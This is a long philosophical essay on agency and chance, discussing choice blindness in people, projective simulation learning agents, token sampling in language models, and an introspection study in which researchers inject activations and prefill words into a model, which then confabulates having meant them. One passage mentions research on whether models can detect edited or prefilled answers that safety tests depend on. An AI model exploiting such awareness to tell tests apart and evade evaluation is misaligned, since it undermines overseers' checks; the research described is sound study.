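Harry Frankfurt, who suggested that people act when they guide their movements, also asked what makes a motive someone's own. In a 1971 paper, he compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings that neither can resist. One hates his craving and wants not to act on it, while the other is glad of his and wants to keep acting on it. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict had made the craving his own by identifying with it, whereas the unwilling addict was more like a bystander to what it made him do.

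Like the addict, the painter has embraced something she didn't choose, in her case the drip. If he can make his craving his own by embracing it, perhaps she can do the same with an outcome.

The addict's case differs from the painter's because he endorses his craving while it is still influencing him, so his endorsement can affect what he does next and why. The drip had finished running before the painter had any attitude to it, so her endorsement can't have helped cause it, but it does explain why the drip is still there.

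The law has a similar idea called ratification. If an assistant buys a painting in a collector's name without permission, the collector can ratify the purchase. The law then generally treats it as authorised from the start, and she has to pay. But nobody concludes that she had told the assistant to buy it. Ratifying the purchase makes her responsible for it, but doesn't mean she intended it beforehand.

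Identifying with a choice afterwards may do more to make it the agent's own than identifying with a drip does, because people have to live with their choices. Suppose Alice tells the neighbour the truth about the car and afterwards stands by it. She admits the same thing to her brother, offers to help pay for the repair, and is more honest the next time. She has made honesty more her own than it was when she was torn. But in the 700 replays where she lied, she might have stood by the lie just as firmly. If she would have endorsed either choice, we can learn little from her endorsement about what she was set on beforehand.

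### The photograph they didn't choose

Saying "I meant to do that" is good evidence of an earlier intention only if people say it much more often when they meant it than when they didn't. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested something close to this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005).

Researchers showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the person had chosen it. Three times with each person, he used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

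After excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, the researchers counted 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of them, or 13 per cent, at the time. Even those who had unlimited time and a pair of dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27 per cent. The researchers later explained the trick and let people who thought they had noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Including these, people detected at most 26 per cent of all the swaps. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would notice a swap in an experiment like this. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness".

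Most people then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned a feature that only the new face had, which can't have been why they chose the original.

This makes accepting a photograph weak evidence of having chosen it. For a rough calculation, suppose that people accept every photograph they chose and 87 per cent of those they didn't. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a woman chose the photograph in her hand, seeing her accept it raises that probability to only 1 / (1 + 0.87), or about 53 per cent.

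The researchers had already found the effect in computer versions of the experiment, where people detected 19 per cent of swaps between abstract patterns, 32 per cent between women's faces and 37 per cent between men's. Some of the same researchers later let shoppers taste jams and smell teas, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

### Did they notice and keep quiet?

Later work has challenged the claim that people failed to notice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 64 people chose between pictures while a camera measured their pupils. In 8 of the 30 trials, a computer then showed them a picture they had not chosen. Their pupils widened more after a swap whether or not they reported it, and questioning afterwards showed that they had often noticed swaps without reporting them. The researchers concluded that people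 usually detect the swap but hesitate to mention it.

Pupils widen with surprise, so this is good evidence that something in the brain registers the mismatch. It is weaker evidence that people are aware of it, especially when they also didn't identify the swap afterwards. Eight swaps also give people more chances to become suspicious than three do. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as an explanation.

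In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Politeness could explain this, but so could trust, since it is reasonable to suspect your own memory first when a competent experimenter hands you a photograph and says you chose it.

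If people did notice that the choice wasn't theirs, they know their own minds better than Johansson and colleagues thought. But their explanations are no better as evidence of intention, because they were knowingly justifying a choice they hadn't made.

Some explanations did preserve a trace of the real choice. One person, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled. Details like this can reveal an earlier intention even when the person endorses the wrong outcome. In the painter's case, her reaching for a cloth is better evidence about the drip than anything she tells the visitor. Choosing between two strangers' faces may also involve only a slight intention to begin with. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form detailed intentions but doubt that they always do.

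### A word put into a model's answer

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reports a parallel experiment on language models made by the AI company Anthropic. A language model writes an answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. For each word in the conversation, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers, and it can use the activations from earlier words when it processes later ones. A researcher can also write part of the answer for the model, and the conversation then continues as if the model had written it.

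The experiment went like this:

1. The researcher gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it thought about on reading it.
2. The researcher filled in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The researcher asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically said it was an accident.
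4. The researcher repeated the conversation, but added a pattern of activations for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared in the answer.

Lindsey found the pattern by recording the model's activations just before it responded to a request to talk about bread, and subtracting its average activations for other words. When Lindsey added the pattern, the model more often claimed it had meant to say "bread", and it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one case, the explanation was so odd that the model withdrew it.

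Lindsey used 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word, and measured how often the model disowned the word. Adding the pattern reduced this significantly, but only within a certain range of layers, and the effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the largest reductions, and many others showed smaller ones. The paper's success rate of about 20 per cent comes from a different test, in which Opus 4.1 had to detect and name a "thought" that a researcher had injected into its activations.

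In one control, Lindsey used the pattern for a different, random word to make sure that the effect depended on the match and not just on a disturbance. In another, Lindsey added the matching pattern only after the word had appeared, during the question about whether the model had meant it, and this had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence accurately, in case the pattern had changed what it read.

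Johansson and colleagues changed the outcome but left people's earlier choice alone. Lindsey changed the outcome and then also the model's earlier state, and this second change altered the model's answer about whether it had meant a word. So the model's claim to have meant a word doesn't depend only on the word being in its output. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with its earlier predictions of what it would say, which he calls its prior "intentions".

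A less interesting explanation is that the added pattern made the sentence itself seem connected with bread. The model's task was to name a word that the sentence brought to mind, so "bread" would then look like a sensible answer, and the model could accept it without checking any record of what it had been about to say. The model's ability to copy out the sentence doesn't rule this out, because a person can also read a sentence correctly and have unusual associations with it. Even if Lindsey is right about the comparison, predicting a word may not amount to intending to say it. Research on planning inside models addresses that question more directly.

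The experiment also shows how the model's reports about itself can mislead. The model was not going to say "bread" until a researcher planted the pattern, yet it then claimed the word as its own. This resembles the case of Alice and the surgeon's device. A report can accurately describe an earlier state inside a system without showing that the state was the system's own.

Most follow-up research has studied injected thoughts rather than inserted words. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detected injected thoughts at moderate rates and never reported one when there was none. Detection was strongest when a model was playing the assistant character it had learned in later training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the detection result in large open-source models,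 but found that the models could detect something unusual without reliably identifying what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, examine whether models can tell that someone has inserted or edited words in their answers, because many safety tests depend on models not noticing.

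Lederman and Mahowald's finding doesn't directly undermine the inserted-word result, which depended on whether the planted pattern matched the word. A general sense that something was odd would not favour "bread" over any other word. The two abilities may rely on different mechanisms, which would also explain why the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect on the inserted words. But the finding is another reason to distrust the details of what models report about themselves. A model's claim that it meant a word may carry some information about its earlier state, even when its explanation for choosing the word is invented.

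## Can chance inside a machine's deliberation belong to the machine?

Lindsey planted a pattern in a language model from outside, which made it doubtful that the resulting state was the model's own. But designers can also build chance into a machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a digital computer with a "random element", such as an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He noted that people sometimes said such machines had free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. He also thought observers normally couldn't tell whether a machine had a random element, because making its choices depend on the digits of pi could produce a similar effect.

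Turing thought chance would help a machine to learn, since he saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies a teacher. A machine that searches at random needn't keep track of what it has tried, while one that searches in order may first have to get through a long stretch without solutions. In a 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that a machine imitating a brain must appear to have free will, and that a roulette wheel or a supply of radium could help it do so. But he added that a random element would not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think.

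Some later writers connected freedom with unpredictability more closely. In 2012, Seth Lloyd proposed a "Turing test for free will". One of its questions is whether a decision-maker can predict its own decisions. He argued that there is generally no quicker way to find out what it will decide than to let it decide, even if it is deterministic. In 2013, Scott Aaronson suggested that freedom might require events to which nobody can even assign probabilities. An ordinary computer would lack this kind of freedom, since anyone could copy its state and run it again. *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (2021), whose title recalls Epicurus, traces the idea that machines can't be free back to Descartes in the 1630s.

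A lottery machine is unpredictable, but it doesn't do anything on purpose. The physicist Hans Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller therefore want chance to do more than make a machine unpredictable. They defend a design called projective simulation, in which chance operates on what the machine has learned.

### A random walk through memory

Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011), in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, describe an agent whose memory is a network of "clips". A clip is a short fragment of real or imagined experience, such as seeing an arrow or moving left. The agent works in cycles:

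1. It perceives something, which activates the matching clip.
2. The activation jumps at random to a connected clip, and may make several more jumps. Stronger connections are more likely to carry it.
3. When the activation reaches a clip for an action, the agent usually performs that action.
4. If the action earns a reward, the program strengthens the connections along the path that led to it.
5. All connections drift back towards their starting strength, so the agent gradually forgets what it has learned.

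They tested the design in an "invasion game". A robot defends a row of doors against an attacker, who shows an arrow and then moves to the next door on the left or right. The defender earns a reward if it blocks the correct door, but it starts with no information about what the arrows mean.

In the simplest version, each connection from a percept s to an action a has a weight, h(s, a). The probability that the percept leads to the action is that weight divided by the total weight of all the connections from the percept:

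p(a | s) = h(s, a) / Σ h(s, a′), where the sum covers every action a′.

At the end of each cycle, the program updates the weights:

new h(s, a) = h(s, a) − γ[h(s, a) − 1] + λ.

Here λ is the reward, which the program adds only to the connection the agent has just used. The forgetting rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and pulls every weight back towards its starting value of 1.

Suppose that a left arrow means the attacker will go left, that each reward adds 1, and that the defender never forgets (γ = 0). When it sees a left arrow, it learns like this:

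| Rewards for blocking left | Weight for left | Weight for right | Probability of blocking left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 9/10 |

The defender sometimes blocks the wrong door, so it will need to see the left arrow about eleven times on average to earn eight rewards. If someone then restored this exact state 1,000 times and showed it the left arrow each time, it would block left about 900 times and right about 100. Like Alice, it does different things from the same state in a stable proportion.

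Forgetting limits how reliable the defender can become. If γ is 0.1, a weight of 9 falls to 9 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 after a failure. With the same γ, a defender that sees only one arrow succeeds about 91 per cent of the time in the long run, according to Briegel and De las Cuevas's approximate formula. But forgetting helps when circumstances change. When Briegel and De las Cuevas swapped the meanings of the arrows after 250 rounds in simulations of 1,000 defenders, the more forgetful defenders adapted sooner.

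### Second thoughts and new moves

A more advanced defender can reconsider before it moves. For each connection between a percept and an action, it stores a tag recording whether the action earned a reward the last time it followed that percept. If the activation reaches an action without a favourable tag, the defender returns to the percept and tries again. With up to R tries, the probability of a rewarded action rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^R, provided that the right action has a favourable tag. With p = 0.9 and two tries, this is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, or about 990 successes in 1,000 replays.

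This is much like a two-stage model, with the random walk supplying a candidate and the tag screening it. The extra reliability comes from the screening.

The activation can also pass through other memories on its way to an action. In one experiment, the defender learned to respond to red arrows before blue ones appeared. When a blue arrow could activate the memory of a red arrow pointing the same way, the defender learned to respond to the blue arrows faster. But if the links between colours were too strong, the activation could jump back and forth between memories of the two colours, making a defender with a deadline arrive too late.

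The agent can even create a clip for a move it has never made. Briegel and De las Cuevas gave it separate motors for horizontal and vertical movement and trained it to go left, right, up and down. The attacker then began to move diagonally up and to the right. Moving right or up brought the agent a reward of 1, which strengthened its connections to both moves. Once both connections were strong enough, the program merged the two moves into a new clip that ran both motors at once, and set the new clip's weight to the sum of the two moves' weights. If each weight had reached 10, the new clip would start at 20, and the agent would try the diagonal nearly half the time. The diagonal move brought a reward of 4, so the agent came to prefer it.

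*On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) emphasises that fictitious experience in the agent's memory can guide its real actions in this way. The designers did not include the diagonal move among the agent's initial options, but they wrote the rule for merging clips, which allowed "right" to combine with "up" and not with "left".

### The cat by the desk

Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, use the design to defend what they call free agency. Free agency is something less than free will, and they think cats and crows have it as well as people. A free agent must make a causal difference and be capable of more than rigid responses, which excludes a thermostat. It must also adapt as it learns, and its behaviour must make sense for it, which excludes a lottery machine.

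They try to show only that such agency is compatible with indeterminism. They joke that someone could do this easily by taking a deterministic world that contains agents and adding a few undetermined events in a distant galaxy. Their own model puts the undetermined events inside the deliberation.

Their example is a cat sitting on the floor beside a sunny desk where its owner is typing. The sight activates a memory of the warmth on the desk. The cat then either jumps up or remembers that it once got attention by disturbing its owner. From that memory, it either jumps or remembers its owner brushing it off the desk. From there, it either walks away or thinks of the warmth again. Suppose that both possibilities are equally likely at each step:

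| Course of the deliberation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Warmth, jump | 1/2 |
| Warmth, attention, jump | 1/4 |
| Warmth, attention, owner's hand, walk away | 1/8 |
| Warmth, attention, owner's hand, warmth again | 1/8 |

In the last row, the cat is back where it started, so the same probabilities apply. The probability that it eventually jumps is therefore (3/4) / (7/8) = 6/7. In 1,000 replays, it would jump about 857 times and walk away about 143 times.

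Müller and Briegel say that the replay argument leaves out everything between the sight of the desk and the action. When the cat walks away, it's because it remembered its owner brushing it off the desk. They also argue that the immediate alternative to jumping is to go on deliberating, not to walk away. By the time the cat walks away, it has had a thought that it would not have had if it had jumped at once, so the two actions don't follow from exactly the same past.

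But Mele's objection can also be raised about an earlier moment. Suppose that in two replays the cat has just remembered getting attention. In one it jumps, and in the other it goes on to remember its owner's hand. Nothing about the cat up to that moment explains the difference. Müller and Briegel accept that no such contrastive explanation is available, but deny that attributing an action to an agent requires one. They seem right about attribution. When Alice remembered the garage, she told the truth for a reason, even though chance had brought the garage to mind.

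### Is it just a loaded die?

Müller and Briegel say that even if the two actions were equally likely, it would be wrong to think of the cat as tossing a coin, because each deliberation follows a path of considerations that the cat's past has shaped, rather than giving only a result as a coin does.

This doesn't apply to the simplest defender. When it sees a left arrow, a single random draw selects "block left" or "block right", with no consideration involved. Adding steps wouldn't be enough by itself. If someone tosses a coin to decide which of two other coins to toss, the result is still a coin toss. The cat's steps help because they concern things that matter to its choice. But Müller and Briegel gave the clips their meaning by labelling one as a memory of warmth and another as a memory of the owner's hand. A real machine would need clips that got their meaning from what it had perceived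 and done.

Critics can also multiply the probabilities along each path, add the results, and get a 6/7 probability that the cat jumps. A die with seven equally likely faces, six of them marked "jump", would give the same proportion. Müller and Briegel accept that such an external description exists, but say it leaves out how the action came about. The calculation is compatible with the steps having happened, but it shows that they give the cat no more influence over the proportion than the die has.

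Müller and Briegel answer that the cat's history, unlike the die's, can change the proportion. The weights record what the agent has done and what came of it. That record explains why a defender with eight rewards blocks left in 900 replays out of 1,000, but it explains the other 100 less well. The weight for blocking right is still 1, the value the designers gave it. The defender's history explains only why wrong blocks have become unusual, because learning has reduced their share from a half to a tenth. The wrong blocks that remain are left over from the starting settings.

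They also point to what happens after a random step. If the defender blocks left and earns a ninth reward, the probability of its blocking left rises to 10/11, so even one random step can become part of the agent's development. But a step can have this effect without being the agent's own. If a technician overrode the random draw and forced the defender to block left, the program would strengthen the connection by the same amount, because the update rule depends only on the percept, the action and the reward. This case is similar to that of Alice and the surgeon's device. If a random step does belong to the agent, that must depend on what led to it as well as what followed.

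### Can anyone run the agent again?

In another, earlier reply, Briegel and Müller question whether it makes sense to replay a real agent at all. Agents constantly interact with their surroundings, so a cosmic ray might hit an agent in one replay and alter the probabilities of its actions, even if none did in the original run. Giving the probability of an action would therefore require describing the whole universe, not just the agent. They add that an agent that stores its history will practically never be in the same situation twice.

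This is true of cats, but it doesn't undermine the thought experiment, because van Inwagen's God restores the whole universe. A cosmic ray that arrived after the restart would be one more undetermined event.

The reply is least convincing for the agents they use as their model. An engineer can save the defender's weights, show it a left arrow, record which door it blocks, reload the weights and repeat this 1,000 times in a few seconds on a laptop. Their more useful point is that a replay can't show how the agent develops if it erases everything the agent learns from the result. But van Inwagen could agree, since he is asking about a single choice.

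### Pseudo-random numbers and quantum memories

If the engineer also restored the seed of a pseudo-random number generator, the defender would block the same door in all 1,000 replays. Briegel and Müller accept that an agent using pseudo-random numbers would behave similarly in most situations. Räz (2016) also notes in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that the model can run in a deterministic or an indeterministic world.

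The two of them reply that a deterministic process underneath the random walk wouldn't help us understand the agent, since it would be only accidentally connected to the agent's development. But the same is true of an undetermined source, since radioactive decay has no more to do with arrows and doors than a seed does. With either source, the weights explain what the defender tends to do, and the source of randomness accounts for the rest.

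This is a problem for the claim that agency needs indeterminism, but not for the weaker claim that the two are compatible. The 2018 paper didn't try to prove the stronger claim, though Müller and Briegel wrote in its notes that they were "quite convinced" of it. Indeterminism has a larger role in their open-access book, *Projective Simulation in Action* (Briegel and Müller, 2025), where they describe quantum indeterminism as a key resource for projective simulation and for agency in general. According to the University of Konstanz's *Can a quantum system have agency?*, they see it as key to genuine agency.

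The book also covers quantum versions of the design, which Briegel and De las Cuevas had already begun to work out. In these versions, what the agent perceives and does stays ordinary, but its clips become quantum states. Suppose activation can reach a clip by two routes. In an ordinary random walk, the probability of reaching it is the sum of the probabilities of the routes. In a quantum walk, each route has an amplitude, which can be negative, and the probability is the square of the sum of the amplitudes:

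| Amplitudes of the two routes | Ordinary sum of the probabilities | Quantum probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1 |
| 1/2 and −1/2 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0 |

Routes can thus reinforce each other or cancel out, and Müller and Briegel report that this can speed up deliberation. They give this speedup as a reason not to settle for pseudo-random numbers, which would rule out a straightforward quantum extension. A deterministic computer can also calculate the resulting probabilities, though this may take much longer for a large network. The speedup comes from how the routes combine rather than from the result being undetermined.

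A quantum memory also makes their reply to the replay argument harder to give. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, when two routes interfere, there is no fact about which one the activation took. If the cat's memory worked this way throughout, we couldn't explain why the cat walked away by saying that the activation passed through the memory of its owner's hand. An explanation that cites a definite path would have to rely on the ordinary random jumps between clips, which Briegel and De las Cuevas also allow.

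The book treats agents as embodied, meaning they are lasting physical things with active powers, not just programs. The design suits this idea because its clips needn't be entries in a computer's memory. *On the convergence of projective-simulation–based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* explains that a physical process could carry out the random walk, with an excitation spreading from one part of a network to another. Chance would then come from the memory's own behaviour, not from a random number generator that the program calls.

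This would answer anyone who thinks of the generator as a coin outside the agent. But whether chance belongs to an agent doesn't depend mainly on where its source is. Ruth chose to follow a coin that was outside her body, while the surgeon's device was inside Alice's.

The book also discusses QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which probabilities express an agent's expectations about the results of its actions. QBism gives agents an important place in physics, but it seems to start from the idea of an agent, so it can't easily explain what makes something an agent. Briegel and Müller say their account doesn't necessarily settle what human agency is based on, but they claim to show that a coherent notion of agency is possible within modern science.

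### Whose aims are they?

Briegel and De las Cuevas define the reward from outside the agent. If they had rewarded the defender for letting attackers through, it would have learned to do that. The defender learns what the arrows mean, but it doesn't choose whether to defend the doors.

Räz gives the best case that control nevertheless passes from the designers to the machine. He argues that agency requires control, and that an agent has to acquire control by learning. At first, the defender's behaviour depends entirely on its designers. As it learns, its responses depend more on the results of its past actions, and the designers gradually hand control over. *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* uses a similarly modest standard when it says that such agents make their "own decisions", meaning that nobody programmed them to take particular actions in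 particular circumstances.

Suppose, however, that an engineer types the weights 9 and 1 into a new defender. It will behave exactly like the one that earned eight rewards. On Räz's view, the rewarded defender has acquired some control and the new one has not, because its designer still decides how it responds. That seems a good reason to blame the designer if the new defender blocks the wrong door. It is less clear that only the rewarded defender is acting when it blocks a door, since a spider that hatched knowing how to hunt would still seem to be hunting.

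An aim also doesn't have to originate with an agent to belong to it. *Portia*'s goal of catching spiders, for example, came from instinct. But *Portia* will starve if she never catches one, whereas nothing bad happens to the defender when attackers get through, except that one of its weights isn't increased. Müller and Briegel require an agent's behaviour to make sense *for* the agent, but admit they haven't fully explained how this applies to artefacts.

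A newer version learns without external rewards. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2025) built agents that learned to interpret ambiguous observations using only the accuracy of their own predictions. The agents could then work out how to reach any target observation in their environment, so their knowledge isn't tied to one task and an aim can be added later. But the designers still chose to have the agents improve their predictions, and an agent that can pursue any target still needs something to give it one.

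### From considerations to intentions

Müller and Briegel avoid the word "intention", partly because philosophers often connect intentions with moral judgement. They call the contents of clips "considerations", and don't suggest that the agent is conscious of them. In one of their examples, someone on a bus absent-mindedly steps on another passenger's toes. The person could have avoided it but didn't intend it, and Müller and Briegel count it as free agency. So even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a projective simulation agent intends anything. Räz says that the model contains no representation of reasons or intentions.

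A weight of 9 is more like a habit than an intention. The defender's weights last and guide what it does, but this one only makes blocking left likely, without settling that the defender will do so. Nothing is settled while the activation is still travelling through the network, and once it reaches an action, the defender usually moves at once. At most, this resembles Searle's intention in action, which guides someone who acts on impulse.

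The tags come closer to Bratman's filter, since they stop the defender from acting on some of the options that come up. But the defender rejects an option because it earned no reward last time, not because it conflicts with something the defender has already decided to do. Briegel and De las Cuevas themselves expect other learning methods to do better on problems that require long-term planning.

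When a person trying to stop an attacker goes to the wrong door, we can ask whether she misjudged the attacker, changed her mind or slipped. We can't sort the defender's 100 wrong blocks in this way, because the simple model doesn't represent the aim of stopping the attacker. It contains only an arrow, two possible moves, and a record of which move was rewarded. A more elaborate agent might choose a part of the wall to defend, keep to that choice for several rounds, and reject any move that would take it elsewhere. It would then have something much more like an intention, even if it had chosen that part of the wall at random.

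## Does random sampling give a language model choices, or take its intentions away?

The defender in the invasion game makes one or a few random draws before it moves. A program that runs a language model usually makes a draw for every word. If a person's every word depended on the roll of a die, we might doubt that she meant any of what she said. But the draws also let a model give different answers to the same question, which can look like choosing.

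### From scores to a word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how a program picks each one:

1. The model processes the conversation so far, including whatever it has already written of its answer, and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. There may be a hundred thousand of them.
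2. The program converts the scores into probabilities.
3. It draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.
4. The model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

The conversion normally uses the softmax formula:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), where the sum covers every token j.

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67.

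| Temperature | Token scoring 2 | Token scoring 1 | Token scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The lower the temperature, the more likely the program is to pick the token with the highest score. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the program always picks that token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

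The program makes the draw using a number between 0 and 1, normally from a pseudo-random generator. Suppose the number is 0.71. At a temperature of 1, the first token covers the numbers up to 0.67 and the second covers those from 0.67 to 0.91, so the program writes the second token. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token covers the numbers up to 0.87, so the program writes the first token instead.

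Hydari and Iqbal point out that a language model's answer is random only if we leave the random number generator out of the description. If an engineer restores the generator's state and uses the same model, preceding text, settings and computing conditions, the program will write the same answer again.

### What still varies at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds up to 1.01.

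Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where one run gave "have" a probability of 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. In another run of the same question, "know" was ahead. The paper tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests a computer processes together). One was a small reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of its answers varied by thousands of tokens. The variation nearly disappeared when the computer kept more digits in its calculations.

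Batch size can affect the answer because it can change the order of the additions. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a test of one fixed prompt gave the same greedy answer when the model ran alone and in batches of 32 and 128. In a batch of 8, the answer differed from the 58th token onward. One prompt isn't enough to show how often this happens, but the company Thinking Machines Lab, which Willison (2025) quotes, considers changing batch sizes the main reason online models' answers vary at temperature 0.

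A user may therefore get a different answer on Tuesday because of how many other people were using the service at the time. The user couldn't have predicted the change, but it didn't come from a random draw. It would also be odd to call it the model's choice, since it is more like the gust of wind that took Ruth's ball.

### Replays that anyone can run

In van Inwagen's thought experiment, God returns Alice to the moment before she answered. An engineer can do something similar with a language model by giving it the same conversation 1,000 times, or by restarting it in the middle of a sentence.

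If the engineer also restores the seed, all 1,000 answers will be the same, apart from differences due to rounding. This replay is stricter and matches van Inwagen's, in which God restores everything. Changing the seed each time gives a spread of answers, but only because the comparison leaves out part of the machine's state, as List's coarser descriptions leave out the particles. The engineer could remove this complication by replacing the generator with a radioactive source, which would not change the model's scores or the probability of any answer.

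With such a source, the early steps of the replay argument are hard to dispute. Buchak doubted that Alice's telling the truth had a definite probability beforehand, but the model's next token does have one, and the engineer can read it off. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. So the model's answer is a matter of chance. The open question is whether this prevents the model from giving that answer on purpose.

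The question matters in practice when a model can act, because a difference of one token early on can lead to a different action later. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support system that receives the same complaint in several runs. In one run it asks the customer a question, in another it checks the account, and in a third it recommends passing the case to a human.

### Variation without authorship

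In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that drawing a token is a kind of choice. His main argument is about moral responsibility. He thinks that only agents who commit themselves to what they do can be responsible for it, and that commitment requires two things.

One requirement is that the agent's states mean something to the agent itself. A person who sees a dog in a yard thinks that there is a dog there, and is mistaken if there isn't. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. The other is that the agent can take its actions as its own, and so stand by them or disown them. Keshet believes that language models meet neither requirement, and that random draws don't help, because randomness brings "indeterminacy, not authorship".

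He extends this to reasoning models. A model may write several solutions to a problem and pick the most common one, but he says it doesn't weigh them as competing reasons or endorse the one it picks.

Keshet is right that variation doesn't amount to choice, as the roulette ball example showed, but that's no reason to think sampling takes anything away. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 wouldn't obviously destroy any commitments a model had, nor would lowering it give commitments to a model that had none. Keshet's case depends on whether the model's states mean anything to it and whether it owns its actions, and he would say the same about a model that never made a random draw. He accepts the compatibilist view that an agent can be free without indeterminism if it responds to reasons, but says that models follow statistical patterns instead. Yet following a pattern might be how a system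 responds to reasons, as Mayr's energy-saving computer responds to facts about insulation.

He also says that developers don't use sampling in training. This is true of the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text written by people. But developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model samples whole answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Random draws therefore help shape the trained model, much as each rewarded block altered the defender's weights.

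Keshet's best evidence against commitment is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without reconciling the two. But if the model can't access the first conversation during the second, it is in the same position as Alice, who remembers nothing from one replay to the next. A better test would be whether the model stands by what it said earlier in the same conversation.

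Rehak (2025) says in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems have their aims set from outside and behave deterministically, and that a chatbot's results vary only because its developers deliberately built random parameters into it. So the variation reflects the developers' decisions rather than any independent agency of the system.

The developers are responsible for including the random draw, though customers who use a model through a programming interface can often set the temperature themselves. But deciding that there will be a draw is different from deciding its result. The organiser of a raffle doesn't choose who wins. And variation doesn't always belong to whoever designed its source. The variation in a young finch's song, for example, doesn't belong to the evolutionary process that produced the finch's brain.

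Rehak also says that agency requires, among other things, a possible alternative outcome. A deterministic system would lack one, and he attributes a random system's alternatives to its makers. On these terms, no pattern of variation could count as evidence that a machine is an agent. His argument that AI systems are not agents therefore depends on his other grounds, including their lack of intentions of their own.

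### What Sita could have said instead

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, connect sampling with meaning. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that all words need such intentions to mean anything on a particular occasion, and that language models don't have them. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, they say, it intends to predict the next token.

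Hattiangadi and Schoubye then compare how Sita and a model would give directions from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita says to take the F train from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street. She could have put it differently, but they say that all the expressions she chooses from could express the same proposition. The tokens a model draws from don't have this in common, and some mean nothing by themselves. Because each draw affects the ones after it, the model may give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions.

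The comparison is uneven because it compares Sita's complete expressions with the model's tokens. The first sound of "Roosevelt" doesn't mean anything by itself either. It would be fairer to compare whole answers. An engineer could draw twenty answers to the question, and if they all recommend the F train in different words, the draw has affected only the wording. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) mentions a similar method by Lin and colleagues that estimates a model's uncertainty by measuring how alike its sampled answers are.

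Sita's options can also express different propositions. The E train runs between the same two stations, so she could just as well have recommended that. Even if nothing settled in advance which train she would mention, she would still mean whichever she said. Alice's two answers contradict each other, but she means each one when she gives it.

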